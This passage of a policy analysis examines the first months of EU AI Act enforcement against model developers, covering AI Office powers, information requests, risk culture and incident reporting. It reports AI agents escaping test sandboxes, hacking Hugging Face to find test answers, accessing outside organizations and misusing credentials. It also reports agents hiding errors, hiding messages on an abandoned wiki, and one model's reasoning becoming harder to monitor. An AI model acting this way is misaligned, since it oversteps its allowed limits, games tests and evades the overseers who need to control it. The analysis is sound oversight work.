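Developers were slower to meet the Act's requirement to publish a summary of the data used to train each model. They had less reason to like this duty because a summary, though easy to write, lets authors and artists check whether the data includes their work and may help copyright owners sue. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers seemed slow to publish summaries and that their disclosures were vague. *Europe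 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission was still pursuing companies without summaries that September.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, describes the AI Office's approach until August 2026 as very cooperative. His firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, so it saw this first-hand.

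Meta had to satisfy the AI Office by other means, as did xAI for the chapters it rejected. Those exchanges are confidential, so the companies that refused to sign are even harder to judge than those that signed.

### What the AI Office can now do

The new powers form a sequence:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers are not enough, or its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to give them access, which can include the source code.
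3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the office's other powers depend on its power to demand information, because officials can't judge a developer without reliable facts about its models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that giving an inaccurate answer or refusing to provide access may itself lead to enforcement. A company could therefore face enforcement over a careless reply even if it isn't suspected of unsafe conduct.

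The Commission also needed a procedure that would survive a challenge in court. A regulation in force since August 10, 2026 covers how developers provide access to a model, how the Commission chooses experts, and how an accused company can see the case file and respond. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

The AI Office may have too few staff to use these powers. In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

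### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said they mostly concerned safety and copyright (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

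According to Mätzler, officials expected a developer to have checked by then whether its model counted as general-purpose and whether it posed a systemic risk, written the necessary documents, and appointed a representative. They also expected it to have signed the EU Code or found another way to meet the requirements in each of the Code's three chapters. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said these covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

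The Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer of an advanced model. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission was already talking closely with some of them. Officials may have learned what they needed that way, but if such talks can spare a company a formal request, they also spare it from having to answer under threat of a fine.

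The replies are confidential, so the public knows little about how ready companies were. The missing training-data summaries suggest that some developers weren't ready. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Both companies are among the best-resourced signatories and had spent years writing about safety. They may have lacked the information that officials wanted, or preferred not to volunteer it.

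The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool, as the chairs had urged when they published the final code. Staff can now tell the regulator directly if they think their company's answers are misleading.

### A duty to have a healthy risk culture

The code's safety chapter mostly prescribes actions, and Commitment 8, which requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", comes closest to prescribing an attitude. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the three measures in Commitment 8.

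Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the managers who build and release a model own its risks, and separate risk staff support and monitor those managers. Auditors check that this arrangement works, and the board oversees everyone. The company must describe the arrangement in its safety framework.

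Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3, on culture, requires companies to take appropriate steps to ensure that these people approach risk in a reasoned and balanced way.

The October report interprets each measure as a lawyer would, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and finally the purpose. It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses mostly on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It lists priorities for all three measures but provides a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

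It makes sense for the checklist to start with responsibilities, since a company can't hold anyone to account until it has decided who is in charge. But they are also the easiest part of Commitment 8 to satisfy on paper. A company could name a suitable person for each of the four roles while its engineers carried on as before. Companies with admired privacy officers had a similar problem if their engineers never met anyone from the privacy staff.

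An outsider can check some of the rest. The AI Office could ask how much computing power a company's safety team requested and how much it got, which would be a good test of Measure 8.2. For Measure 8.3, it could look for a release that managers delayed because a junior employee objected. A company could stage one such case for the regulator, but it would find it hard to invent years of dated emails and meeting notes.

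Other signs of culture are harder to interpret. If nobody uses the whistleblower tool, the staff may be content or afraid to use it. Current and former employees of leading AI companies spoke publicly about their fears in 2026. This could mean people in those companies feel free to speak, or that they had raised their fears with their managers first, without result.

Hungary has proposed checking more directly by putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The American nuclear industry's inspectors learned a lot about attitudes by spending time in plants. But they were experienced plant operators, and the AI Office would have to compete with AI companies to hire people with equivalent experience.

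### Agents outside their test environments

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how signatories behave than their frameworks are. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment with no internet access. AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known cyber incident in which systems not yet available to the public acted autonomously.

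The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Two older incidents at OpenAI came to light in September. For two months in the spring, its agents had passed messages to each other in about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki. In May, other agents had used RubyGems, an online library of software, in ways that OpenAI and outside researchers describe very differently.

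| Incident | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 | Yes |
| Anthropic and three organizations | Anthropic, in July | Not confirmed, but in talks with the Commission by July 31 |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Outside researchers, then OpenAI on September 5 | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside researchers, in September | None by September 18 |

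OpenAI reported the most serious incident, but it had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and an investigation would probably have led to OpenAI. The wiki and RubyGems cases are better tests of what a signatory does when it doesn't expect to be found out. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they said anything in public.

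The Next Web also reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki, although Regnier would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets appear to rely on the same remarks by Regnier, so one of them may have misunderstood him. The date matters more than whether a report exists, because the Act requires one "without undue delay" and OpenAI might have sent it only after the researchers published.

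There is no such doubt about the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents performed harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

### Was OpenAI required to report?

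The EU Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the report has to explain what happened, who was affected, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The same summary lists updates every four weeks until the company resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

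When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said that it and the wider AI community lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is when a model does things its developer did not intend (Euronews (2026)). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replies that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU code, but concedes that the incident fits none of the code's categories well. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so OpenAI may not have broken the law or the code.

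Even if OpenAI did nothing illegal, its conduct is evidence against internalization. A company that accepts the purpose of incident reporting would want the regulator to know that its agents had spent two months where they shouldn't have been, whether or not the text named that situation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. A lawyer might well advise that reading, but a company that adopts it is treating the duty as a legal risk to minimize.

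On September 16, OpenAI announced its own reporting framework and disclosed six further cases involving unreleased models. These included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. None of these cases had already become public, as the Hugging Face attack had, so OpenAI did more than the code's text required. But the disclosure also came after two weeks of embarrassing news and six weeks after fines became possible. It will be more informative to see whether OpenAI keeps publishing such cases once attention moves elsewhere.

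Arnold and Llerena argue that the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois may not cover even the Hugging Face attack, because most of the categories in those laws require serious physical harm or enormous damage. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader laws.

### Signatories and refusers

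The incidents don't show that signatories were safer than companies that refused to sign. Google, another signatory, announced on September 18 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test. Borak also lists Meta, which refused to sign, among the companies whose models had been involved in hacking incidents, bringing the total to three signatories and one company that refused.

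The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became known partly because those companies test their models for hacking ability and disclosed what went wrong. A developer that never runs such tests would have no escapes from them to report, and one that runs them without proper monitoring might not notice an escape. Both would look better in a count of disclosed incidents, so such a count can't show that signing made companies careless.

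### How the Commission responded

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials were in talks with both companies by July 31, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In early September, Regnier warned developers that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what a company would do next. On October 9, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and whether people can still monitor what models do.

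The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in mid-October. Officials wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. By December 6, none had opened. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

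A case against either company would be legally difficult, so four months may not be as slow as it seems. The Act exempts research, and much of it applies to products already on the market. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release.

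The Commission says a developer's duty to assess and reduce risks lasts from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. On that reading, failing to foresee that a model might escape from a test could be a violation even if no customer ever used the model. This is sensible policy because a developer's most capable and least restricted models are often ones it hasn't released, but judges may decide that the duty lawmakers wrote is narrower. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

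The penalties are also poorly suited to this kind of case. Banning an unreleased model from the European market causes its developer no immediate loss. Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can shut down the model involved and say it now uses a different one. A fine would still hurt the company, as would an order affecting its released models.

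### Whose definitions?

The dispute over the wiki is part of a larger argument about whether the AI Office can hold companies to terms they helped define. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that it can't do so properly. The EU Code sets the stages at which a company must disclose information, but mostly leaves the company to decide what is relevant and how to describe it. A company can therefore present a judgment about acceptable risk as if it were a technical result.

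Martino Lena's best example is OpenAI's published report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When OpenAI tested the model's abilities, the model refused some of the dangerous tasks. A refusal could mean that the model lacked the ability or that its safety training worked. OpenAI counted each refusal as if the model had completed the task, so that it would be more likely to overestimate a danger than to miss one. That choice was cautious, but it was OpenAI's to make, and another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look safer.

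A second example is more worrying. According to the same report, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on having trained it to behave well, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. More research could improve the monitoring, but it can't settle how much is enough, and for now the developer decides that.

Martino Lena proposes that regulators publish a list of the points at which developers have to make safety judgments, and that companies record what they decided at each one and why. Officials could then see, for example, that one developer consistently makes the less cautious choice. Lena opposes having the AI Office set fixed safety standards because the technology changes too fast.

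The opposite view is that enforcement is impossible without shared terms, even imperfect ones. The Act's requirement to reduce systemic risks is so general that a company could defend almost any conduct. Pandit suggests judging companies against the code instead, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add protections when a risk is no longer acceptable. Officials can ask for the reassessment and check its date.

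The first months of enforcement support each view in different parts of the code. The reporting deadlines have been useful because they are precise enough for outsiders to compare what OpenAI did with what it had signed. The company had to argue that its case fell outside the categories of harm that the deadlines cover. Those deadlines don't come from the companies' own frameworks, and the categories largely repeat the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the gap OpenAI relied on came mainly from lawmakers.

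Martino Lena's criticism is stronger where the code uses words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". A promise to add protections when a risk becomes unacceptable means little if the company decides what is unacceptable. The AI Office can challenge a company's definition, but must first find out what it is. OpenAI's new framework could cause the same problem for incidents. It filled a gap within weeks, much faster than lawmakers could have, and the next version of the code may borrow from it. Companies would then again have written the first draft of a rule about themselves. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such incidents.

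### After four months

It is too early to say whether enforcement made signatories more careful, because the incidents, the new enforcement powers and a public argument about slowing down AI development all came between July and September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. A company that improved its test environments that autumn could have been responding to any of these, or to the shock of learning that its own agents had got into someone else's computers.

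The AI Office already holds some of the evidence that could help decide between these explanations. The date of OpenAI's report on the wiki, if there was one, would show whether the company told officials before it had to. The replies to the August requests would show which signatories had kept up their risk assessments during the year without fines, and which wrote them that summer. Officials could compare both with the replies from Meta, which faces the same law but never signed the code.

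Minor incidents will be better evidence of whether the EU Code changes companies' behavior than another attack on the scale of Hugging Face, which any company would struggle to hide. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in 2027, does no damage, and leaves no trace that an outsider could find. If a signatory reports it within days, and companies that refused to sign report similar incidents late or not at all, that would be good evidence that the Code made a difference. However, the companies that signed may have been more willing to report in the first place.
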